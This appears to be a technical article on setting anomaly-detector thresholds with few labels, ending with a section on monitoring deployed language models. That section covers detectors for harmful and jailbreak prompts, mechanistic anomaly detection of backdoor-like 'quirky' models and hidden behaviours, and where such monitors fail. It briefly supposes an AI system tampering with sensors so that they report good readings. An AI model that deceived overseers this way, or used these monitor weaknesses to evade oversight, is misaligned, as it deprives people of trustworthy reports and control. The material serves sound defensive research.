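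A million inputs a day also means a million tests. Dividing α = 0.05 equally among them would keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, but an alarm would then require a p-value of at most 0.00000005, and p-values that small require about 20 million held-out scores. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a more practical option that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, to a chosen level q. It sorts the N p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/N, and raises alarms for the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

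With 10,000 held-out scores, detector F's smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. At q = 10%, the procedure would need about 1,000 inputs with that p-value to raise any alarms. On an average day, about 100 normal inputs and 60 shifted ones exceed every held-out score, so it raises none. With 200,000 held-out scores, the smallest p-value is 0.000005, and the procedure needs only 50 such inputs to raise alarms. About five normal inputs and 60 shifted ones have that p-value, so it raises about 65 alarms, nearly all of them genuine.

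All these p-values use the same held-out scores, so they are not independent. *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) proves that the dependence is positive and that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. This guarantee again holds only on average over held-out samples.

### Extreme-value thresholds

An engineer without enough held-out data can fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate. The usual method picks a preliminary threshold u that a share pᵤ of the scores exceeds, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which determines how heavy the tail is. The threshold for a target alarm rate α is

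T = u + (σ/ξ) · [(pᵤ/α)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(pᵤ/α) if ξ is zero. Suppose 2% of scores exceed u, σ is 1 and the target is 0.01%. The threshold is then 5.3 above u if ξ is 0, but 9.4 above it if ξ is 0.2. With 30 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.18, so the data could hardly distinguish these two cases.

The method also adds hyperparameters. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, monitored two European Space Agency missions and retrained their detectors each month on the previous month's data. They set u at the 98th percentile, required at least 30 excesses, and aimed for an alarm rate of 1%. To prevent jumps in the threshold, they averaged each new estimate with the previous threshold, weighted 5% to 95%, and limited the monthly change to 5%. They fixed all these values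 in advance without labels.

Alcarria and colleagues warn that the 1% is a target, not a guaranteed false-positive rate. The detectors exceeded that target on both missions, flagging 2.3% of normal samples on the first and 19.9% on the second. Part of the excess may come from merging alarms less than six hours apart into one event. Month-to-month changes in the telemetry could also explain it, because a fit to last month's scores can't account for a change in what is normal. The detectors found 41% of the events on the first mission and 62% on the second.

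Percentiles, p-values and tail fits all leave the detection rate unknown. Detector A scores inputs by their distance from zero, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it raises an alarm when |x| exceeds 3.29. With the same normal data and threshold, it catches 76% of inputs from N(4,1), 39% from N(3,1), 10% from N(2,1), and almost none from a sensor stuck near zero.

### Shifted inputs in the reference data

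If shifts already occur in the stream, the reference data probably contains some of them. A group of similar anomalies can make its own region look normal, as the twenty nearly identical frauds did for a nearest-neighbour detector with k below 20. No threshold can correct this, because the anomalies' scores are already low. Isolated anomalies instead get high scores, which push the threshold up.

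Suppose detector B, which scores an input by x itself, should raise alarms on 0.1% of inputs. Its threshold on clean N(0,1) data is 3.09, and it catches 46% of inputs from N(3,1). If 1% of the held-out data already come from N(3,1), the threshold rises to 4.29 and the detection rate falls to 10%. The rate cannot be higher because the alarms cover only 0.1% of the held-out data, which is a tenth of the shifted share. If only 0.01% of the held-out data are shifted, as in the stream, the threshold rises only to 3.10. Contamination therefore matters most when its share exceeds the intended alarm rate.

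Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version for conformal p-values. If the held-out data contain n₀ normal and n₁ shifted inputs, the false-positive rate is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of those shifted inputs that score at or below the threshold. With 970 normal inputs, 30 shifted ones, α = 2% and half of the shifted inputs above the threshold, the bound is 0.5%. Counting gives the same answer. About 20 of the 1,000 held-out scores lie above the threshold, 15 of them belong to shifted inputs, and that leaves 5 of the 970 normal ones.

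The false-positive rate can exceed α only if the shifted inputs tend to score lower than normal ones. Even if all 30 shifted inputs scored below the threshold, the rate would be at most 2.06%. Contamination of the held-out data therefore reduces detections far more than it increases false alarms.

Removing the highest scores without checking them lowers the threshold too far, because some belong to unusual normal inputs. Bashari and colleagues propose having a person label the m highest-scoring held-out inputs and removing only the confirmed anomalies. Their proof that this approximately preserves the false-positive rate requires m to be at most α(n + 1), which allows only 10 labels for n = 10,000 inputs at α = 0.1%. Labelling more inputs also worked in their experiments.

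They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 images, with six other image collections as the source of anomalies. The target false-positive rate was 1%, and a person's 50 labels were simulated by revealing the true ones. The last two columns give the increase in detection rate over leaving the contaminated data alone:

| Contamination | False positives, data left alone | False positives, top scores removed unchecked | False positives, 50 labels | Gain from 50 labels | Gain from perfectly clean data |
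|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

Using the 50 labels on a random sample and keeping only its normal inputs led to no detections, because the smallest possible p-value is then about 2%. The gains are relative, so a 79% gain can still mean a low detection rate if few anomalies were caught before.

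More contaminated data can make a badly chosen threshold worse. Some engineers set the threshold at the highest score in the held-out data, which rises whenever an anomaly with a higher score gets in. In *DQS* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2025), this rule had an F1 of 0.16 after one day of simulated recordings from a car's powertrain and 0.04 after 28 days. With the best possible threshold, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.68 over the same period, so the detector itself was improving.

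### Testing a batch instead of single inputs

Shifts too weak to detect in single inputs may still be detectable in a batch. Suppose 0.1% of a batch is shifted and each shifted input scores three standard deviations higher than it otherwise would. The batch mean rises by 0.003 standard deviations, and its standard error is 1/√N standard deviations for N inputs, so the rise equals three standard errors when N is one million. At the stream's own rate of 0.01%, N would have to be 100 million, which is 100 days of inputs. Rare shifts also dilute the signal in kernel two-sample tests.

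Counting high scores takes far fewer inputs. If the threshold is 3.09, 0.1% of normal inputs and 46% of shifted ones score above it, and the excess over the normal rate reaches three standard errors after about 42,000 inputs instead of a million. But the engineer has to know the normal rate precisely, because the shift raises it by only 0.046 percentage points. If the threshold comes from 10,000 held-out scores, the 0.1% rate is uncertain by about 0.03 percentage points.

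Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, combine the conformal p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers and to give a lower bound on their number. The best way to combine them depends on the shift:

- Simes' test suits a few strong outliers. It reports a shift exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would raise at least one alarm at the same level.
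- Fisher's method, based on the product of the p-values, suits many weak outliers. It needs an adjustment because the p-values share their held-out data and so tend to be low together.
- The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, based on their average, is the most powerful rank test against one particular kind of weak shift.

The method was tested on particle collisions. Each test set had 10,000 events, of which between 0% and 15% came from an unusual decay. The bounds on the number of unusual events were more informative than the number of individual alarms from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, especially with Fisher's method or the rank test.

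In another experiment, an adversary drew three normal inputs at a time and kept the one closest to the boundary of a one-class SVM. The scores of these outliers were less spread out than those of normal inputs, so all five standard tests failed to detect them. Another test, which estimates the distribution of the outliers' scores, succeeded. It might also detect a stuck sensor, whose readings are individually ordinary but too similar to each other.

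Magnani and colleagues choose among six classifiers and several tests for each batch while preserving the false-alarm guarantee. Trying them all and keeping the most striking result raised too many false alarms. But they assume the reference data is clean and leave contamination to future work.

### Alarms that accumulate over time

A stream doesn't come in fixed batches, so the engineer also has to decide how long to wait before raising an alarm. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up small daily deviations. Let z be the number of high scores today minus the usual number, divided by its standard deviation. The running total is

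S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − κ)

and the system raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance κ makes the total drift back towards zero on normal days. With κ = 0.5, daily values of 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0 give totals of 0.7, 0.5 and 2.0.

In the stream of a million inputs, a threshold of 3.09 gives about 1,000 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of 32. If 100 inputs a day now begin to score three standard deviations higher, they add 46 alarms, so z rises by about 1.5. These are approximate averages with κ = 0.5:

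| h | Time between false alarms | Delay before detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 days | 4.8 days |
| 5 | 930 days | 5.9 days |
| 6 | 2,600 days | 6.9 days |

Each extra day of delay makes false alarms almost three times rarer. A rule that tests each day separately, with a false alarm every 930 days, would take about 18 days to detect the same shift. Accumulating evidence helps less with large shifts, which either rule would probably detect on the first day.

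κ again depends on the unseen shift, since the method works best when κ is half the expected rise in z. The usual number of high scores also has to be accurate. If the threshold's true false-positive rate is 0.13% instead of 0.1%, there are 300 extra alarms every day, and the system reports a shift at once. The engineer can avoid this by counting high scores over several weeks of operation, but any shift already present in those weeks becomes part of the usual number.

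### What a few labels add

A few labels can improve a poorly set threshold. Correia and colleagues queried the labels of 1, 5 or 10 recordings after each of days 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on all the labels collected so far. Their strategy selects recordings whose anomaly scores develop differently over time. With one label per round, it reached an F1 of 0.53 by day 28, compared with 0.24 for querying the highest-scoring recording, 0.16 for querying a random one and 0.04 for using no labels. With ten labels per round, random querying did better than their strategy, with an F1 of 0.60 compared with 0.46.

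That reversal is hard to interpret because the standard deviations reach 0.25. Their strategy's F1 even rose to 0.57 when they flipped 10% of the labels. With 30% of labels wrong, the F1 of random querying fell to 0.21, which was still higher than without labels. After the first day, when the detector was poor at any threshold, labels did not help.

Choosing the detector itself takes more labels. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on training data in which known faults made up 0.05% to 20% of the examples. With fewer than about 20 known faults, the nearest-neighbour detector and the local outlier factor did best. Methods that learn from labelled faults overtook them at 25 to 50 faults, depending on the problem. The number of faults mattered more than their share of the data, and extra normal data rarely made a significant difference. The simpler detectors also benefited from the labels,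 which were used to choose k and to remove known faults from their training data.

With very few faults, even selecting a detector by validation AUROC is risky. When 1,000 training examples contained five faults, the selected detector's test AUROC could be as much as 48 percentage points below its validation AUROC on the two-feature problem and 13 points below on the ten-feature problem. These figures leave out the most extreme 2.5% of simulations. With 50 faults among 10,000 examples, the drops were at most 3.7 and 2.2 points.

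Known anomalies can also improve the p-values directly. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) use these anomalies to re-weight conformal p-values in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*.

Labels from checked alarms show how many alarms are genuine, but not how many shifted inputs the detector misses. To measure that, someone has to label inputs regardless of their scores. If one input in 10,000 is shifted, finding ten by random sampling takes about 100,000 labels. If the detector caught six of those ten, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still runs from 26% to 88%.

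## Monitoring a deployed language model

A company that runs a language model may want to know when users start sending prompts unlike the ones it tested, or when the model reaches an answer in an unusual way. It can log thousands of ordinary prompts a day, but it may have no examples of future problems. A language model also produces far more signals than a boiler or a stream of payments, so the engineer has more settings to choose.

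### Signals and their settings

The simplest signal is a prompt embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the whole prompt. A detector can also use the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Perplexity summarises these probabilities as the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is high when the model predicts the text badly.

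The model's internal activations contain the most information. At each layer, the model computes a vector of activations for every token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per vector produces about 66 million numbers for a 500-token prompt, which the detector has to reduce to one score.

| Setting | What the engineer chooses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The depth at which to take activations | The shift may not be visible at that depth |
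| Pooling | How to turn the vectors of many tokens into one | A short strange passage can disappear in an average |
| Components kept | The number of principal directions | The shift may lie in a discarded direction |
| Covariance shrinkage | How much variance to add in directions where normal data hardly vary | Too little amplifies noise, and too much hides small faults |
| Neighbours or kernel scale | The distance at which two prompts count as similar | With thousands of activations, most distances are nearly equal |
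| Time window | The number of prompts to test together | A short window misses slow drift, and a long one delays the alarm |

A small calculation shows how much pooling can matter. Suppose one activation follows N(0,1), independently, on each of the 400 tokens of a normal prompt. In one shift, ten of the tokens rise by 3. In another, all 400 rise by 0.2. These are the AUROCs if the detector scores a prompt by the average or by the maximum over its tokens:

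| Pooling | Ten tokens rise by 3 | All 400 tokens rise by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Averaging over tokens suits a change of topic or style that runs through the whole prompt, while taking the maximum suits a few strange words. A third option is to use only the last token, which assumes that the model has carried the relevant information forward to it.

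The time window matters because the mix of prompts can change even when every prompt is ordinary. If the share of prompts about programming rises from 5% to 8%, that is about two standard errors in a window of 200 prompts and about six in a window of 2,000.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Many monitors fit one Gaussian to the reference vectors and score a new vector z by

MD(z) = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

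where m is the mean of the reference vectors and S is their covariance matrix. (This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks inputs in the same order.) Take the two boiler sensors with a correlation of 0.9. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre, but the first has an MD of 4.2 and the second an MD of 80, because the sensors almost never disagree that much.

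When there are more activations than reference prompts, the engineer again has to shrink S or keep only some of the components. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes the amount of shrinkage from the reference data alone, by minimising the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. Using it to tune a detector assumes that a more accurate covariance estimate gives a better detector, which was false in the earlier test on ImageNet features.

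Fitting a single Gaussian also assumes that the reference data form one cluster. Suppose half the prompts concern cooking and half concern tax, and one feature has a mean of −3 for cooking and 3 for tax, with a variance of 1 in each group. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 10. A garbled prompt with a feature value of 0 then has an MD of 0, the lowest possible, while ordinary prompts average 1. *Rainproof* (2022) shows clusters of this kind in the features of a translation model and attributes failures of the distance to them.

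The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from a Gaussian with mean m₀ and covariance S₀ that the engineer fits to broad background text:

RMD(z) = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m) − (z − m₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − m₀)

The log density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half of MD. RMD is therefore twice the log of the background density divided by the reference density, plus a constant. RMD ranks inputs in the same order as the density-level method does when the background text is the reference measure.

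The subtraction removes variation that all text shares. Suppose both means are zero and a feature has variance 1 in the reference data. If it also has variance 1 in the background text, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to MD but nothing to RMD. If its background variance is 25, the same deviation adds 15.4 to RMD. RMD therefore relies on shifted inputs looking more like the background text than the reference data do. It can miss an input that is unusual relative to both the reference data and the background text.

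### Early results on summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested both distances on models that summarise or translate text. They averaged the final layer's vectors over the tokens of either the input or the output. They had trained the summariser on BBC news, so they fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples and the background Gaussian to 10,000 examples of web text. These are the AUROCs for some of the other collections they used as shifts:

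| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| MD of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| RMD of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| MD of the output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| RMD of the output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than those of BBC articles, so they appeared more ordinary. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A model can give a stock sentence like this a high probability, which may explain part of the difference.

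Ren and colleagues describe their scores as having no hyperparameters. They do not report tuning on shifted data, but they still had to choose the final layer, the averaging over tokens, the background text, and whether to use inputs or outputs. For CNN and Daily Mail, the choice between inputs and outputs changes the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.651 to 0.944. Outputs worked better for summaries and inputs for translations, but an engineer would need labelled shifts to find that out.

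The comparison with nearest neighbours has a similar difficulty, because it used k = 1,000 from earlier work and searching for a better value would have required a validation set. On inputs from CNN and Daily Mail, this untuned detector had an AUROC of 0.887 and beat both distances, but it did worse than RMD on the other datasets.

For the translation model, the RMD of the input detected legal texts with an AUROC of only 0.389. Changing the background text lowered this to 0.269 but raised the AUROC for a set of news discussions from 0.866 to 0.916. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them better than its own held-out data, so there was no need to tune a detector to catch them.

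### Detectors for harmful requests

More recent work uses these methods to detect harmful requests without training on any. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a detector on 200 safe prompts. The detector finds the direction in which the safe prompts' last-token activations vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation vector. The score is higher when that angle is less likely under a Gaussian fitted to the safe prompts' angles. On six variants of two small Qwen models, the detector's AUROC for harmful against safe prompts ranged from 0.937 to 0.964.

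The score treats large and small angles alike, which is necessary because harmful prompts can shift the angle in either direction. Their angles were 2.4 standard deviations above the safe average in the base version of one model and 2.5 below it in the base version of the other. Flagging only large angles because that worked on the first model would give an AUROC of about 0.01 on the second, assuming Gaussian angles.

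Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector without harmful prompts, but chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the labelled harmful prompts used for testing. Llorente-Saguer argues that this hardly matters, because the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across the 24 layers. But a fall from 0.96 to 0.88 would triple the share of wrongly ranked pairs. The number of components also matters, since even the best setting with two to four directions gave an AUROC 0.033 to 0.063 lower than one direction did.

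The harmful prompts also had nearly identical angles, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the safe ones. All the harmful prompts came from one collection, AdvBench, and Llorente-Saguer suspects that they share a sentence template. If so, the detector may be responding to the template. The high AUROC would then partly reflect the difference between two collections, as Lee and Kang found with images.

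*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with six models and about 206,000 safe examples per model. The test used the activations for the last token of the model's response. The unsafe data were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and prompts that other researchers had written to make models misbehave.

Their own detectors start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector with a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some of the models had 4,096 activations per vector, 16,384 features, and about 100 active features per input. The simpler detector works in four steps:

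1. Group the safe examples into clusters by their features.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often in the safe data.
3. Assign a new input to the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Score it by its distance from that centre on the features kept.

A second version learns a separate set of features for each cluster and scores an input by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs its activations. These are averages over the five larger models:

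| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The new detectors are only slightly better than older ones on average. The differences are larger at a fixed false-positive rate, and they don't follow the AUROC ranking. On Ministral 8B, the one-class SVM had a lower AUROC than the detector based on frequent features (0.829 against 0.914) but caught slightly more unsafe inputs at a 5% false-positive rate (69.4% against 67.5%).

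Chen and colleagues took activations from the middle to late layers and did not tune the layer on AUROC. The evidence about their other settings is less clear. To test whether keeping only some features helps, they compared their method with the best result from a version that used all features and varied the number of clusters. Selecting that best result requires labelled unsafe data. Restricting the features raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on GPT-oss 20B but made no difference on LLaMA3 8B. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. An engineer without labels could easily have picked that version, because it follows the local structure of the data more closely.

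They also explain why detection can work with so many features. On LLaMA3, after keeping only the features most active in a typical cluster, 22 principal components account for 90% of the variance within it, which makes safe data easier to describe. Their theorem bounds how often a detector fitted to a finite sample disagrees with its ideal version on safe inputs. They note that one cannot tell from the structure of safe data alone whether even the ideal version separates unsafe inputs from safe ones.

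### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The detectors above flag unusual text or unusual activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model reached its output by an unusual internal process, even if the prompt and the output both look ordinary. For example, an AI system could report good sensor readings because it had tampered with the sensors.

Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a task with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs. The detector has to decide which untrusted inputs the model processes abnormally. It may use the untrusted inputs during fitting, but without labels. There is no accepted definition of abnormal processing, so researchers rely on test cases where they have built it in.

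Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it named a character like Bob. The trusted inputs were easy questions with Alice-like names. The test inputs were hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names, so the detector had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule while ignoring changes in difficulty and names.

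An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version in its *MAD research update*. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection with Mistral became harder or stayed equally hard on every task except modular addition.

They tried several sources of features. Some detectors used activations, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one of its components produced a different output. Attribution is closer to the idea of an internal process. These are average AUROCs for detectors fitted only on trusted inputs:

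| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution was slightly better than plain activations on Mistral but worse on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. It reports better results from methods that evaluate a whole batch of test inputs together.

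One such method, called quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data and gives them extra weight when measuring distance. It raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But it uses unlabelled test inputs that already contain the anomalies, so it can't catch the first anomaly to arrive. Two other methods that used the test inputs did no better on Mistral than the best detectors fitted on trusted inputs alone. Such methods would be less useful when anomalies are rare, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) warns that clustering activations without labels struggles in that case.

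AUROC varied widely between tasks. Llama's mean was about 0.9 or higher on all five kinds of arithmetic but close to chance on questions about city populations (0.494) and sentiment (0.528), although the model had learned the faulty rule for both. Mistral's mean on the population questions was 0.909. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging. It found that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for the two types of character were. Measuring that distance requires labels, so engineers can use it to help explain a failure but not to predict one.

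Trying more detectors might not reveal the failure either. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97. Because of this agreement, a consensus method could rate both detectors as reliable even on tasks where both fail.

### Combining layers

The Mistral and Llama experiments also show how much depends on the layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, Llama's mean AUROC over single layers was 0.925 on addition, and its best layer reached 1.000. Picking that layer takes test labels, but combining the scores from all layers does not:

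| Model and detector | Task | Mean over single layers | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, local outlier factor | Addition | 0.855 | 0.999 |
| Mistral, local outlier factor | Hemisphere of a city | 0.732 | 0.846 |
| Mistral, quantum entropy | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.630 | 0.814 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis distance | Modular addition | 0.867 | 0.964 |
| Mistral, classifier trained on misconceptions | Addition | 0.447 | 0.408 |

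Combining layers often works better than choosing one blindly, but it assumes that anomalies raise the score at most layers. If most layers rank anomalies below normal inputs, as in the last row, combining them can make the result worse.

Two methods from 2026 build this idea into the score. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, and combines the layers' scores in a Mahalanobis distance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. It presents the method as free of tuning, but using changes between neighbouring layers assumes that misbehaviour causes sudden jumps there.

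*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the monitored model's activations across layers on benign prompts. After training, a prompt gets a high score if the two models' activations on it differ. The training text must not contain the hidden behaviour, or the second model would learn to reproduce that too.

### An illustrative tuning plan

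The following plan adapts the method of withholding classes to prompts. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an engineer has 20,000 reference prompts from ten weeks of traffic and wants to tune a one-class SVM on activations. Four layers, two ways of pooling and five kernel scales give 40 candidates. Choosing among them assumes that at least one can detect the shifts that matter. The scales are multiples of the median distance at each layer, since activations tend to grow with depth and a fixed scale would mean something different at each layer. The engineer runs the language model once on all the prompts and stores the pooled vectors, which take about 2.6 GB.

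Next, the engineer sets aside the last three weeks of prompts and sorts the other 14,000 by topic and language. Six topics and three languages are large enough to withhold in turn. For each one, the engineer fits every candidate on 80% of the remaining prompts and computes the AUROC for separating the withheld group from the other 20%. This assumes that a detector that recognises a withheld topic or language will also recognise a new kind of prompt.

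That assumption is weaker here than for image classifiers. Mondal and colleagues retrained the classifier without the withheld classes, so those images were new to the network. The language model has already learned all nine groups, so withholding a group makes it new only to the detector. Text that is new to the language model itself could change the activations differently. This plan is for engineers who can't describe the coming traffic, and those who can might use a method like MetaOOD instead.

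The later weeks need different treatment because they contain mostly normal prompts, and a good detector should not flag them just for being recent. The engineer sets each candidate's threshold to flag 1% of held-out prompts from the first seven weeks, then measures its alarm rate on each of the last three. This assumes that future drift will resemble the drift over those weeks. Four of the candidates might give these results:

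| Layer and kernel scale | Average AUROC over nine groups | Lowest AUROC | Average alarm rate in later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, median distance | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.2% |
| Layer 20, median distance | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.5% |
| Layer 20, twice the median | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.4% |
| Layer 28, median distance | 0.91 | 0.69 | 3.8% |

Layer 28 has the highest average but would almost quadruple the alarms within weeks. Layer 20 barely detects one of the groups when its scale is set to the median distance. Doubling that scale lowers the average by 0.02 but raises the worst case by 0.16, so the third candidate, layer 20 with the doubled scale, is a sensible choice. Choosing by an equally weighted average assumes that all nine groups are equally good models of the next shift, while choosing by the worst case allows for a shift that may resemble the hardest group. The worst case also gives one small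 or badly sorted group a lot of influence. As a check, the engineer can choose the settings using six of the groups and test them on the other three.

The threshold should come from fresh traffic, since the engineer has used all 20,000 prompts for tuning. If 100,000 prompts arrive each day and reviewers can read 200, the alarm rate should be 0.2%. With 10,000 new prompts, the engineer sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score. Because of sampling error, reviewers should expect roughly 155 to 245 alarms a day. This holds only while later traffic resembles the fresh sample.

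Finally, the engineer refits the chosen detector on ten random halves of the reference data and compares the 200 prompts each version ranks highest from the same day's traffic. If two versions typically share 170 of them, the result depends little on the sample. If they share only 60, most of what reviewers see depends on which half was drawn, and the engineer should prefer a more stable setting. This check assumes that an unstable ranking is a poor one. A stable ranking may also be poor, because every version may make the same mistake.

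### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to such monitors is that they measure how unusual an input is rather than how harmful it is. The first Welsh prompt a model receives may be unusual but harmless. A question about a dangerous dose of a drug may be routine from a nurse but harmful from another user. If both type the same words in the same context, a detector that uses only the text or the activations gives them the same score, whatever its hyperparameters.

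Chen and colleagues provide strong evidence for the first half of the objection. They expanded the test data with two harmless collections that the detector had not seen during fitting, one of everyday situations to complete and one of requests for help. The AUROC of the detector based on frequent features fell from 0.937 to 0.712 on LLaMA3 and from 0.915 to 0.386 on Qwen3. On Qwen3, the detector therefore tended to rate harmless inputs as more unusual than unsafe ones. Across the six models, false-positive rates on harmless inputs ranged from 12% to 92%.

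A few labels corrected most of this. The unsafe inputs and the new harmless ones fell mainly into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model and reduced the false-positive rate on harmless inputs to at most 4.1%. But the labelled inputs came from the same collections as the test data. Inputs from a third harmless collection, or inputs with a new kind of harm, might fall into clusters whose scores the engineer had adjusted for other data.

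These detectors are easier to justify when they only select inputs for people to review. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic suggests running an anomaly detector beside a trained monitor. The monitor would catch typical cases of a known harm, and the detector would flag rare inputs that the monitor might miss. People would label the flagged inputs and use them to improve the monitor. Anthropic presents this as a research idea and does not report using it in a product.

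To estimate roughly what such a filter could add, suppose that 50 of the 100,000 daily prompts are harmful and reviewers read 200. If they chose prompts at random, they would see a harmful one about once every ten days. On LLaMA3, the detector based on frequent features caught 45.7% of unsafe inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag about 5,000 prompts a day, about 23 of them harmful, so a random 200 of the flagged prompts would include about one harmful prompt. That is about nine times as many as sampling from all prompts would find, but more than 99% of what reviewers read would still be harmless. The advantage could disappear if a new harmless topic becomes popular.

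The classifier trained on unsafe examples caught 90.5% of harmful prompts on the same model at the same false-positive rate. It is clearly the better tool for known kinds of harm. The detector is worth its share of the reviewers' time only if it finds harmful prompts that the classifier misses, which its overall AUROC does not measure. An engineer can estimate this by training the classifier without examples of one known kind of harm, then counting how many of the harmful prompts it misses reach the top of the detector's ranking. Because this test relies on labels of past harms, the estimate is reliable only if the next kind of harm stands out from ordinary traffic about as much as the withheld one does.
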